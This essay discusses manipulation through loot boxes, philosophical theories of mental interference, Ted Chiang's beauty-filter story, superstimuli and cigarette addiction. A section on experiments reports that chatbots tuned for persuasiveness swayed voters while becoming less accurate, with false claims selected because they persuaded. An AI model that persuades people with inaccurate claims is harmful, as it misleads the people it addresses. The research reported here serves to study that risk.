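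Suppose a loot box costs $2 and has a 1 percent chance of containing a certain sword. On average, a player will need 100 boxes, or $200, to get it. But the chance of not finding the sword in *n* boxes is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is about 37 percent for 100 boxes. About one player in twenty will still not have it after opening 298 boxes and spending nearly $600. Some games limit these losses with a "pity timer", which guarantees the item after a set number of failures.

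Psychologists call this arrangement variable-ratio reinforcement, in which a reward arrives after a number of actions that varies unpredictably around an average. Ferster and Skinner described its effects on pigeons in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). Pigeons on such a schedule peck quickly and steadily, and they continue for a long time after the food stops. One explanation is that they are used to long runs of pecking without food, so they can't tell when the food has stopped for good. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule.

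### Loot boxes and gambling problems

People with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* (Garea et al., 2021) combined the available surveys and found a correlation of about 0.26. This is far larger than the figure for subliminal advertising, but it means that problem gambling accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in spending. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close et al., 2021) found that the top 5 percent of spenders brought in about half of the revenue, and that spending rose with the severity of gambling problems but not with income.

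Most of these studies survey people only once and rely on what they remember spending. The correlation could mean that loot boxes lead people into gambling, that gamblers like loot boxes, or that impulsive people are drawn to both. Spicer and colleagues (2022), in *Loot boxes and problem gambling*, asked people who used loot boxes and gambled whether one had led to the other. About a fifth of the gamblers said that loot boxes had led them to gamble, and about a fifth of the gamers said that gambling had led them to loot boxes.

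Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed several hundred young adults for six months. Among those who did not gamble at the start, people more involved with loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling by the end. The study shows that the loot boxes came before the gambling, which a one-time survey cannot do, but an impulsive person might still take up loot boxes first and gambling later without one causing the other. Only an experiment could settle whether loot boxes lead to gambling, and it would be hard to justify giving randomly chosen teenagers money for loot boxes to see whether they became problem gamblers.

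The link between loot boxes and problem gambling may also vary between countries. In *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, Xiao, Fraser and Newall (2023) surveyed 879 players in China and did not find the usual correlation, but only 87 of them had gambled in the past year, which is too few for a good test.

The evidence is therefore stronger on who pays for loot boxes than on what loot boxes do to people. A product that takes large sums from people with gambling problems can harm them even if it did not cause those problems. But this harm would not show that the influence is manipulative, since an honest casino could cause the same harm.

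### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. Unlike someone who argues or threatens, a manipulator takes over people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, without their noticing.

Vicary's flashes had no effect, but they otherwise fit this account perfectly. Loot boxes fit it badly, because the player sees the box, knows the contents are random, and in some countries can look up the odds.

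A defender of the hidden influence account could say the box is visible but its effect on the player is not. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about Uber, the ride-hailing company, which sent drivers messages telling them they were only $10 away from earning $330. A driver could read the message without noticing that it exploited people's preoccupation with goals. However, in related work quoted in Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Susser and colleagues say an influence is hidden only if the target could not easily become aware of it by trying. Anyone can find out about variable-ratio rewards in a few minutes. In the Chinese survey, most buyers had seen the odds, but fewer than a fifth of them said they had spent less as a result. Either the rest were content to gamble, or the boxes can work on people who know how they work.

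Klenk rejects the hidden influence account because people can manipulate each other openly, for example with a guilt trip. In Sunstein's example, a father who wants his grown child to visit hides nothing, and the child may see exactly what he is doing and still feel obliged to come.

Dropping the requirement of secrecy creates what Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. If people see an influence and go along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, but if they go along unwillingly, it begins to look like coercion. Klenk's solution is to define manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator picks a way to get someone to do something without caring whether it shows them any reasons they may have to do it. A mugger with a knife shows the victim an excellent reason to hand over the money. The guilt-tripping father may also have a good reason to offer, but he chose his words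 because they work, without caring whether they convey that reason.

Klenk's account applies to both subliminal advertising and loot boxes. Vicary chose his flashes to sell popcorn, not to tell anybody what was good about it. A developer who tries several box designs and keeps whichever sells most is also careless in Klenk's sense, however openly the game displays the odds. On this account, disclosure might not stop a loot box from being manipulative.

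This account depends too heavily on motives. If two developers sold identical loot boxes, one because players buy more of them and the other because it sincerely believed that surprise is part of the fun, only the first would be manipulating players. Players would feel the same pull from both, and a regulator would need internal documents to tell them apart. Article 5 of the AI Act reduces this dependence on motives by covering techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so good intentions alone don't exempt a company. Outside the subliminal cases, however, the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive.

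### Interference with the mind

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Douglas looks at how an influence works. Most people agree that a stranger who strokes the back of someone's neck on a crowded train has wronged them, even if the touch does no harm. Douglas argues that everyone has a similar right against interference with the mind, and that subliminal images and loot boxes can infringe it.

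Douglas supports the right partly by an argument from cases, which he also set out in an earlier article. In one case, Lucien has been feeling gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and passes a small current through the mood centres of his brain, which cheers him up for a week. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, judges that this wrongs Lucien, then repeatedly changes the story to rule out explanations of why.

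The housemate gave Lucien no chance to refuse. But people affect each other's minds all the time without asking, for example by telling a stranger to look at the sunset, so a right to refuse must rest on some deeper right. The current may have reduced Lucien's control over his mood, but the treatment still seems wrong in Douglas's variation, where a brain tumour was causing the gloom and Lucien had no control over it to lose. The current may also have made his mood less independent of other people, but the treatment still seems wrong in another version, where a barista was already causing all of the gloom by secretly drugging his coffee.

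Douglas then changes the case to rule out the remaining suspicion, that the housemate interfered with Lucien's reasoning or his capacity to direct his own life. The gloom now occurs only in dreams in which Lucien lies on his back and watches clouds go by. He never remembers these dreams, and they don't affect his waking life. Douglas thinks that brightening them without his consent would still wrong him, at least mildly. It would also seem more intrusive than a current that changed his brain by the same amount without affecting his mind, so a right over the body does not fully explain the wrong. Douglas concludes that the best explanation is a right over the mind.

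In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) compare two well-meaning baristas. One slips an antidepressant into a sad customer's coffee, and the other slips an asthma drug into a wheezy customer's. Both drugs interfere with the body to a similar degree, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a different way.

These arguments are only as strong as a reader's reactions to the cases. Forgotten dreams about clouds are weak grounds for a right, and the example won't persuade someone who objects only to the electrodes. Douglas's second argument in the book avoids this weakness by starting from self-ownership. If people own themselves, they own their minds, and ownership normally includes a right against interference. Self-ownership is a controversial premise, but libertarians often use it to argue against government interference.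 If Douglas is right, those who do so also have a reason to object when a company interferes with people's minds.

In the book, an action interferes with the mind if it significantly alters a person's mental states through a process that is insensitive to reasons for or against the change, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary, *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). Suppose someone comes to believe that it will rain. If a friend pointed to dark clouds, the belief came from a process that responds to evidence, and a clear sky would not have produced it. If a neuroscientist stimulated the right part of the brain, the belief would have appeared whatever the weather.

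In his 2024 article, Douglas was sure only that purely physical influences count as interference. But he also imagined playing the sleeping Lucien the buzz of a lamp that had been on when Lucien once received good news, so that he felt some of the old happiness in his dream. This works by mental association, yet it seems to be interference too. The book's test covers it because the association would operate whether or not Lucien had anything to be happy about.

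A subliminal image that attached pleasant feelings to a brand would fail the test for the same reason, since it would work equally well for a terrible drink. Loot boxes can influence the same player in two ways, and only one of them fails the test. A player who wants the sword, checks the odds and decides that ten boxes are worth $20 is responding to reasons. But unpredictable rewards also build up an urge that would grow in much the same way if the next box were a waste of money. The test can't show how much of a player's spending comes from this conditioning, which is a question for psychologists.

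Douglas allows that people can waive the right. An adult who understands conditioning and buys a loot box for the excitement has arguably waived it, but a ten-year-old probably hasn't.

### Whether manipulation reduces autonomy

Many critics of manipulative technology object that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to act on reasons and goals that are really their own. In *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that these critics take too much for granted. They think the link between manipulation and lost autonomy is an empirical matter rather than true by definition, so researchers who claim that an online technology has reduced people's autonomy need to show it by studying those people.

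Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps users question social conventions and work out what they want from life. A user named Cordula stops seeing several old friends, devotes herself to training for a triathlon, and comes to endorse all of her choices on reflection. Klenk and Hancock say that she is autonomous by the usual philosophical standards and yet seems manipulated. The example is not entirely convincing. If the app gave Cordula good reasons and she weighed them, it may simply have persuaded her. If it influenced her in some other way, her autonomy is open to doubt.

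Their demand for evidence still stands even if the example fails. Susser and colleagues could meet it by claiming only that manipulation usually reduces autonomy, but they would then need studies showing how often it does. Douglas has a more direct reply, because the right he defends doesn't depend on autonomy. The case of the forgotten dreams was meant to show that a person can suffer a wrong to the mind without losing any control or reason.

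If an influence can be wrong without reducing autonomy or causing harm, showing that it is wrong does not show that a government should ban it. Douglas and Forsberg therefore distinguish moral rights from legal ones, and say that they are not at all convinced that their arguments justify a legal right. A law with a threshold of significant harm, such as Article 5, requires evidence about effects whichever account of manipulation is correct.

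### Perfume and ordinary marketing

Douglas's test may condemn too much. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on his research project, names this as the most important objection to the right, because the right might make some standard marketing techniques unacceptable. Cheerful music in a shop and an attractive model beside a car seem to work whether or not the goods are worth buying. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, argue that if violations are everywhere, the right trivialises some of the harms it is meant to address. They also think the right is superfluous, since older ideas such as manipulation, privacy and exploitation already explain most of the wrongs.

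One response is to accept the result. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, and concludes that advertising and nudging that give no reasons infringe this right, as does brain surgery without consent. This position is consistent, but it implies that most shopkeepers act wrongly, and so does a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level.

Other defenders try to narrow the right. Sean Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, answers Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel by comparing the mind to other systems that need a boundary to hold together, but he denies that every crossing without consent must be a trespass. Douglas leaves out trivial influences, just as waving a hand near someone's arm doesn't count as assault even though it stirs the hairs on it. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), he writes that the seriousness of an interference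 may depend on how important the altered mental state is, either because much else in the person's mind depends on it or because the person cares about it. A compulsion that takes up a teenager's evenings would then matter much more than a passing fondness for a brand of crisps.

Douglas also thinks other considerations can outweigh the right. This makes a broad right less alarming, because an influence may infringe it and still be justified, but somebody then has to decide which infringements are serious enough to forbid. If officials decide, the worry about state power returns. However, the theory also applies to officials. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction* lists endless newsfeeds, randomised rewards and drugs for rehabilitating criminals as influences that bypass people's capacity to respond to reasons. A government that relied on Douglas's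 test to restrain game companies would also have to apply it in its own prisons.

The size of an influence does not explain every hard case. Douglas gives the example of someone who attracts their date by wearing perfume. The effect may be considerable, and the two people haven't discussed it beforehand, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong. Perhaps people who go on dates accept this sort of influence in advance, much as interviewers expect candidates to dress up. Or perhaps smelling nice is itself a reason to enjoy someone's company, so the attraction does respond to reasons. But if a pleasant scent can be a reason, a game developer could argue that the thrill of opening a loot box is one too.

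## Ted Chiang's beauty filter: engineered input and aesthetic effect

A beautiful face, like perfume, influences people without giving them reasons, and they usually don't object. Ted Chiang's *Liking What You See* (2002) is a science fiction story about a medical procedure that removes this influence and a campus vote on whether to require it.

### The procedure and the vote

The procedure is called calliagnosia, or "calli" for short. An agnosia is an inability to recognise something that the senses register. Joseph Weingartner, a neurologist in the story, explains that people with calli can tell a straight nose from a crooked one, and clear skin from spotty skin, but have no aesthetic reaction to the difference. Doctors give them a programmable drug and use a helmet to direct it at the brain circuits that judge faces. The helmet can also switch the effect off. People with calli still seem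 to enjoy looking at most of what other people enjoy, though they respond less warmly to some portraits.

Students at Pembleton, a fictional American college, propose adding calli to the code that every student accepts on enrolling. Their leader, Maria deSouza, calls calli "assisted maturity". Most people know that looks are no guide to honesty or competence, but they still treat attractive people as more honest and competent. The main character, Tamera Lyons, grew up with calli because her parents chose it for her. She has it switched off when she turns 18 and finds out a day later that she is pretty.

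Both sides of the campaign use questionable tactics. A public relations firm secretly pays four students to argue against calli, and a leaked memo shows that it sought good-looking ones. DeSouza, who supports the proposal for the sake of equality, decides to exploit students' disgust with advertising to pass it. After a speech by Walter Lambert, the president of a national calli association, 54 percent of students support the proposal. The day before the vote, Rebecca Boyer speaks against it for People for Ethical Nanomedicine, a front for cosmetics companies. The proposal loses by 64 percent to 36.

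Activists then release two versions of Boyer's speech. The firm had used software to adjust her intonation, facial expressions and gestures so that viewers would react as emotionally as possible. People who saw the original thought she spoke well, while people who saw the broadcast version found her extraordinarily dynamic and persuasive. The activists conclude that the software probably changed many votes. Chiang leaves this uncertain, because Boyer also had a good argument. She points out that some people will always refuse calli, and if a manager among them promotes the pretty employees, colleagues with calli won't be able to see it.

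### Choosing a filter, imposing one, and tuning a message

A person who freely chooses calli raises few difficulties, because they don't override anyone else's choice. Warren Davidson, a first-year student who used to hate his own reflection, can now talk to a girl who would once have made him nervous. Lawrence Sutton got calli years before the campaign because advertisements kept drawing his attention. Tamera's former boyfriend, Garrett, tries life without calli at her urging, dislikes what he sees in the mirror, and goes back to it.

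However, the benefits of calli depend partly on whether other people have it. Jolene Carter is tired of wondering whether men like her or only her looks. She would accept calli if the whole campus had it, but sees no point in getting it alone, because other people would treat her as they do now. A compulsory rule could give her something she wants but can't get by herself. This is the story's best argument for compulsion, and it isn't paternalistic in the usual sense, since much of the benefit goes to people whom others would have judged by their faces.

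Even so, a compulsory filter would be a very unusual rule, because it would change how people respond to what they see or hear. Brazil's loot box ban restricts suppliers, as did the Soviet ban on Shostakovich's symphonies. A Muscovite in 1948 could not hear the Eighth Symphony in a concert hall but could still love it, which a filter would have prevented. In this respect the Pembleton proposal goes further than anything the Soviet repertoire office attempted, although students could vote on it, repeal it, or transfer to another college. Fair procedure makes such a rule much less dangerous, but it does not answer someone who thinks a majority should not decide what other people find beautiful.

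Enforcement would be intrusive too. DeSouza says that software can detect calli from the way people's eyes respond, but only if everyone on campus wears a camera and shares the data, which her group does not want. Tamera eventually decides that she has nothing against calli itself, but objects to other people, whether her parents or a student organisation, deciding that it would be good for her.

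Boyer's speech raises a different problem, because the firm left viewers' responses intact and exploited them. Lambert considers a filter against this too, in which doctors would induce aprosodia, an inability to hear emotion in a voice, along with an agnosia for facial expressions. He can't recommend it, because people with both would find it very hard to communicate with anyone. A filter against shampoo advertisements does viewers little harm, but this one would leave them much worse off. The case for restricting the sender is stronger when the audience has no reasonable way to defend itself.

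At the end of the story, a manufacturer announces glasses that let wearers switch an agnosia on and off at will. DeSouza now hopes that people will use calli at work and turn it off among friends, which would need no compulsory rule. Lambert hopes they will turn on the stronger agnosias whenever they watch a video.

### Six ways to win over a voter

Suppose a student has not decided how to vote, and a campaign could make her feel warmer towards its spokeswoman in any of six ways. It could attach electrodes to her head while she sleeps, or slip a mood drug into her coffee. It could put up a poster of the spokeswoman with her face retouched, broadcast a speech enhanced by software, or commission a stirring song. Or it could send a spokeswoman who happens to be beautiful. Suppose also that each method makes the student feel equally warm. Most people would call the electrodes an outrage and see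 nothing wrong with sending the beautiful spokeswoman, but they would disagree about where between those two the methods stop being wrong.

One way to divide the series is by how the influence feels. A directly engineered input is a stimulus someone chose for its measured effect on a response, regardless of what it shows or says. An emergent aesthetic effect is a response that comes from perceiving and appreciating something as a whole. An electrode seems to belong clearly to the first category, and a song that moves someone to the second.

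Tamera notices a difference of this kind. When she sees a handsome boy in the canteen, she imagines that he might be nice and wants to meet him. She watches a shampoo advertisement with a model in it about five times and can't look away, but has no wish to meet the model. For her, seeing the model is more like watching a sunset or fireworks.

But people can't reliably tell from the feeling whether its cause was engineered. Boyer's audience thought they were watching a gifted speaker, so a directly engineered input felt to them like an aesthetic experience. The journalist Virginia Postrel, discussing research on attractiveness in *The Truth About Beauty*, writes that people respond to beauty in the same visceral way whether it is natural or artificial. Unengineered beauty can also feel like an intrusion. When a teacher tells Tamera's class that many words for attractiveness, such as "charm",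 once referred to magic, Tamera strongly agrees, because she thinks seeing someone very good-looking is like being under a spell.

A rule based on feeling would also favor skilled manipulators. A clumsy mood drug might leave the student wondering why she was suddenly so cheerful, while a better one would make her fondness for the spokeswoman seem entirely her own. The better drug would pass the test, although it is more troubling. Feeling compelled from outside may be good evidence that something has gone wrong, but the lack of that feeling does little to show that all is well.

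### Direct and indirect interventions

Another possibility is to draw the line according to the route an influence takes into the mind. In a 2014 article that Douglas and Forsberg call seminal, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed that the law recognise a right to mental self-determination. They observed that the law protects bodies and brains systematically but minds only piecemeal. Their proposal would treat direct and indirect interventions differently.

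An indirect intervention, such as a poster, a remark or a song, reaches people through their senses, and they process it psychologically. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electric current, changes the brain by physical or chemical means and bypasses those processes. Bublitz and Merkel base the distinction on these different causal paths rather than on any theory of how mind and brain are related, because everything that changes a mind also changes a brain.

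Bublitz and Merkel think the difference between direct and indirect interventions matters because people have some control over what comes in through perception. They can look away from a poster, doubt a speaker or compare a remark with what they already believe, but they have no such control over an electric current applied to the brain. People who live together must also tolerate a lot of indirect influence, since otherwise they could hardly speak to one another. Freedom of speech protects much of this influence, but no comparable freedom entitles anyone to drug a stranger's coffee. On this view, direct interventions without consent are therefore presumptively wrong, while indirect ones are usually permissible, though Bublitz and Merkel also want the law to take manipulation of people's decisions more seriously.

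In *Neuroethics* (2007), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that the distinction matters much less than people suppose. He starts from the idea that people do some of their thinking with things outside their heads. If someone with a failing memory relies on a notebook, tearing out its pages is a lot like damaging their memory. Levy concludes that, other things being equal, altering the external things people think with is morally on a par with altering their brains. He also offers a weaker version of the principle for readers who believe that the mind is entirely inside the head. On this version, any reason for objecting to altering someone's brain counts equally against altering their surroundings, to the extent that it applies there.

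The principle does not imply that electrodes are harmless, since it could equally well imply that people take advertising too lightly. Bublitz and Merkel can reply that other things are seldom equal, because people can usually resist a poster but never an electric current. But then the ability to resist explains the wrong, and whether an influence acts directly on the brain is only a rough guide to it. An excellent enhanced speech may be harder to resist than a weak dose of a drug. Calli also complicates the view that direct interventions are inherently opposed to self-determination, because it acts directly on the brain and Sutton uses it to resist advertisers' influence.

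In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, Douglas challenges the distinction in another way. He describes two university cafeterias that want customers to eat more healthily. One puts the healthiest food at eye level. The other sprays a safe drug into the air that gives anyone who inhales it a mild desire for vegetable flavours. Customers could find out about either measure, but most never think of it. Many people find the nudge harmless and the spray wrong.

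Defenders of nudges often say that a nudge introduces no new kind of influence. Some food has to be at eye level, so prominent food would have influenced customers anyway, and the staff only change which food is prominent. Douglas points out that this defence has to ignore two differences. The new arrangement is deliberate, while the old one may have been accidental, and the new one pushes customers towards different food. If these differences were always morally important, the defence would fail for nearly every real nudge.

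But once defenders set those differences aside, the same argument excuses the spray. Chemistry already influences every choice of lunch. A hormone affects how thirsty people are, low blood sugar makes them impatient, and pregnancy can produce cravings. The cafeteria merely replaces one chemical influence with another, and like the nudge, the spray is deliberate and steers people in a chosen direction.

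Douglas considers the possibility that the drug might produce a stronger or stranger desire than ordinary body chemistry does, but he can stipulate a milder drug. Nudges also vary in strength, since a salad at eye level does not attract people in quite the same way as the bottled water it replaces.

The other reply is that the spray violates customers' bodies. Douglas takes this more seriously, but he notes that the right to bodily integrity is usually thought to rest on deeper rights, such as personal autonomy, and critics say nudges infringe those too. Defenders of nudges normally respond by setting three conditions. People should know that influences of this type are in use, they should be able to avoid them easily, and the influence should not exploit any irrationality. A well-publicised and avoidable spray could meet all three and still seem wrong.

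Defenders of nudges must therefore accept the spray, admit that some ordinary nudges wrong people, find a better explanation of how the two differ, or insist on the difference without explaining it. Douglas thinks an explanation based on the body is the most promising, though nobody has yet worked it out. His argument shows that "people would have been under some influence anyway" is a weak excuse for either, but not that a nudge is as bad as a spray. Advertisers use a similar excuse when they say that pretty faces have always sold things.

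### Testing the other differences

If the test is whether an influence bypasses perception, the electrodes and the drugged coffee fail and the other four cases pass. Boyer's speech is among those that pass, although it is the influence that most frightens Lambert. The test also fits subliminal messages poorly. Vicary's flashes were supposed to enter through viewers' eyes like any other image, and people objected because the images bypassed awareness rather than the senses. A test based on awareness would still allow the speech, since the audience heard every word.

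Responsiveness to reasons is a better test for the speech. It is the basis of the right against mental interference that Douglas defends, and it separates what Boyer said from how the software made her sound. Her point about invisible discrimination was a reason to vote no, whereas the improved delivery would have helped a terrible argument just as much. But a naturally gifted speaker can also make a terrible argument sound good, and a song in a minor key can make people sad for no reason.

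As with perfume, a song's beauty may be a reason to be moved by it, but the beauty of a retouched face is also a reason to enjoy looking at it. A more careful version of the test would ask what the beauty is a reason for. A model's beauty is a reason to look at a poster but not to buy the shampoo. Tamera enjoys the advertisement without noticing what it is for, so it hardly manipulates her. This version explains quite a lot, but it still classes national anthems and hymns as manipulation, because they turn people's love of a melody into devotion to something else.

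The maker's aim does not seem to be the real difference, since songwriters also want to make people cry, often for money. It does not help much that nobody designed the beautiful spokeswoman's face. The public relations firm in the story chose students partly for their looks, which turned natural beauty into a campaign tool. Aims can also be mixed. Tamera uses software that simulates make-up during a video call because she wants Garrett back. She later decides that she was trying to cheat, but insists that she is not like the advertisers, because she loves him and they only want money.

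Software like the firm's suggests another test, which is whether the input was optimised by feedback. A designer can measure how people react, keep whatever increases the reaction, and repeat the process many times. This can find effects that no one understands, including the designer. But songs, comedy and films are made this way too. Producers rework a chorus until listeners respond to it, comedians try out jokes in small clubs and drop the ones that fail, and film studios change endings after test screenings. The natural face is also a product of feedback if, as Weingartner says, people evolved to judge faces as signs of a good mate.

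What the designer measures may matter more than the use of feedback. A comedian optimises for laughter, which is what the audience came for, whereas a firm that optimises a speech for votes pursues something its viewers never asked for and might reject if they knew. This difference depends on the relation between designer and audience, so nobody could detect it by examining the speech itself. It also varies by degree. A streaming service that measures how long people listen is measuring partly what they want and partly what the company wants.

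The last candidate is room to reflect. People who can sleep on a decision have a chance to notice that a speaker charmed them, which is why some purchases have cooling-off periods. Lambert says charismatic people make listeners forget their objections until it is too late. However, Pembleton's students had until the next day to think about Boyer's speech, and many still changed their minds. A mood drug that lasted a week would leave time to reflect, but the person would spend all of it in the altered mood. A concert often leaves no room to reflect, but nobody minds because the audience has nothing to decide.

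None of these tests separates the electrode, the drug, the retouched face and the enhanced speech from the song and the natural face. The tests may still be useful together, even though no single one is conclusive. An influence that somebody optimised for a goal its audience does not share, and that works equally well for good and bad choices, is much more suspect than one with only one of these features. A law based on such a combination would have to name particular features of a product or practice, because engineered influence is far too broad a category.

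### Superstimuli and the right to be tempted

Lambert's case against advertising depends on how strongly its images affect people. In his speech he compares natural beauty to coca leaves, which people can usually chew without serious trouble, and calls the retouched beauty of models "the cocaine of good looks". Biologists, he says, would call it a supernormal stimulus. A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything natural.

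The idea of supernormal stimuli comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen. Etcoff (2017), in *Supernormal Stimuli*, describes how herring gull chicks in his experiments pecked more at big red knitting needles than at the beaks of adult gulls, presumably because the needles were longer and redder. Plovers preferred eggs with more striking contrast than their own. A gull chick normally gets food by pecking at the red spot near the tip of a parent's yellow beak, and in nature it seldom meets anything redder, so its preference for red evolved without an upper limit.

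Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) applies this to markets. Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gives the example of a candy bar, which contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food early humans could find. Those tastes used to be a reasonable guide to nourishing food. Manufacturers can now provide the taste without the nourishment, and they have less incentive to add nourishment because nobody can taste it.

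He then argues that if people have a right to be tempted, companies will supply "as much temptation as can be sold". Each company only needs to make its product slightly more tempting than its main competitor's, and Yudkowsky suggests that a game 5 percent more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. If companies took turns outdoing one another by 5 percent, temptation would more than double in 15 rounds, although no company had decided to double it. This can continue past the point where customers are harmed. Yudkowsky notes that at least three people had already died after playing online games for days without rest, though he accepts that such cases were exceptional.

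Yudkowsky answers the usual reply, that adults can say no, by arguing that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy. In Chiang's story, Sutton makes the same complaint about advertisements. The psychology behind this claim has not held up well. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues tried to replicate its best-known finding, that one act of self-control weakens the next, in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect. But the argument still works without that claim, because someone who has to resist temptation at every street corner loses time and attention even if their resolve never weakens.

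This raises the question of whether publicly displayed temptation is a negative externality, meaning a harm to people outside the transaction. Etcoff, whom Postrel quotes, has a related worry. She says many people now see more images of women in the media than actual women, and that this changes their idea of what is normal. Someone who never buys the shampoo may still become less satisfied with their own face or their partner's.

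The argument has limits. Markets also sell restraint, including diet food, website blockers and quiet train carriages, so companies can profit by helping people resist other companies' products. A superstimulus can also be harmless. A trained choir in a cathedral is probably more stimulating than any sound in the ancestral environment, and few people want protection from it. Tamera thinks the comparison with cocaine is overdone, since nobody steals to pay for more advertising. A critic of a particular superstimulus needs evidence that it harms people, not just that they respond to it strongly.

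Yudkowsky doubts that governments can solve the problem. He argues that regulators advance their careers by preventing spectacular failures that reach the newspapers, and have little reason to focus on products that slightly harm many people. He asks whether a government should ban advertisements for chocolate cookies, or shopfronts that openly say "Ice Cream", and does not recommend it. But he adds that a problem can be real even if the government cannot fix it. His argument therefore supports critics of commercial persuasion who see a real problem, as well as critics of paternalism who distrust government solutions.

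### What a filter would remove

The simplest objection to filters is that people would lose things they value. Daniel Taglia, a literature professor in the story, says that hearing a great soprano or watching an Olympic athlete does not make him feel inferior, and asks why seeing a beautiful person should be different. He expects students to demand an agnosia for music next. Ellen Hutchinson, an older sociologist, admits calli might have spared her some pain as she aged, but suspects she would not have wanted to give up being young and good-looking.

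Beauty may also carry information about health. The online essay *Not Loving Liking What You See* complains that Chiang neglects why beauty evolved. It argues that beauty is largely a collection of signs of health and youth, so a society that stopped responding to it would choose partners differently and gradually become less healthy. Readers replied that make-up and surgery have already weakened the link between beauty and health, and that people who wanted healthy partners could look for health directly. The author conceded that the health argument was not the real objection. The argument is weak in any case, because it concerns changes over many generations and largely ignores medicine.

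The story contains better examples of lost information. Weingartner tried calli for a day but would not keep it, because he sometimes relies on subtle impressions of a patient's appearance to make a diagnosis. Boyer is also right that people with calli would find it harder to catch others favouring the beautiful. But the parents of disfigured children had good reason to move near Tamera's old school, where a class of twelve-year-olds elected a girl with burn scars as its president. Calli hides evidence of prejudice when only some people have calli, but it largely removes the prejudice when everyone does.

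Tone of voice carries information too. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) report four experiments showing that people can persuade others by changing their pitch, volume and other vocal qualities. The technique did not depend on listeners failing to notice it. Speakers who were trying to persuade sounded more confident, and listeners took this as a sign that they believed what they were saying. That inference is sensible, at least when the confidence is real, but someone with aprosodia could not make it.

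These findings also suggest what was wrong with Boyer's speech. If confidence is evidence of belief, software that adds confidence creates false evidence. A retouched photo similarly shows skin that the model doesn't have. Both are ordinary deception, which the law has dealt with for centuries and which people can object to without a theory of aesthetics. The song is different because it usually doesn't mislead listeners about the singer.

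Deception depends on what the audience expects. People know that actors act and that politicians rehearse, so they discount a polished performance a little. Boyer's viewers could not discount the effect of software they had never heard of. A label on the video would have helped them, but if such software became common, people might start to distrust every confident speaker, including sincere ones. Lambert fears instead that ordinary people would come to seem dull beside enhanced ones.

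### Experiments on persuasion by AI

Researchers have since found that software can persuade voters, though through typed conversation rather than an enhanced voice. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier elections. The one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

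In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes such conversations persuasive by testing 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Some of this training used feedback much as Chiang's firm might have, by predicting which of several replies would persuade people most and choosing that one. Tailoring the conversation to the individual made little difference.

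The volunteers in both studies had agreed to take part, whereas a voter at home can close the window. A shift on a scale also does not necessarily change how someone votes. However, both teams used models from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones are now available.

In both studies, the chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts and evidence. When Lin and colleagues told a chatbot not to use facts, it became much less persuasive. Persuading people with facts looks more like persuasion than manipulation, since they were weighing what they took to be reasons. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Some of the reasons were false, and the optimisation had selected for them because they persuaded people. Lambert's agnosias would not have protected people from this, since the conversations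 contained no voices or faces.

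## Cigarettes: addiction, paternalism and the ban on sales

Companies have advertised cigarettes with cowboys and film stars, but cigarettes also influence people chemically. Nicotine acts directly on the brain, as a mood drug slipped into coffee would, except that smokers buy it knowingly. Democracies have restricted cigarettes for about sixty years, starting with mild measures such as printed warnings. Britain has now passed a law under which some adults will never be able to buy cigarettes legally.

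### How cigarettes create dependence

Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within about 20 seconds. It triggers the release of dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn which actions to repeat. A regular smoker's brain adapts to nicotine, so when the level falls, the smoker becomes irritable, concentrates poorly and craves a cigarette. The next cigarette relieves these symptoms. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs from each reinforces the habit more than 70,000 times a year.

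Manufacturers made it easier to become addicted to cigarettes. In *Golden Holocaust* (2011), the historian Robert Proctor emphasizes flue-curing, which dries tobacco with heat and preserves its sugars. This makes the smoke mild enough to inhale, while cigar smoke is usually too harsh. Companies also added ammonia compounds, which turn more of the nicotine into a form that evaporates easily, though researchers disagree about how much this raises the dose. They put tiny holes in the filters of "light" cigarettes, which diluted the smoke in the machines that measured tar, but smokers compensated by drawing harder or covering the holes with their fingers.

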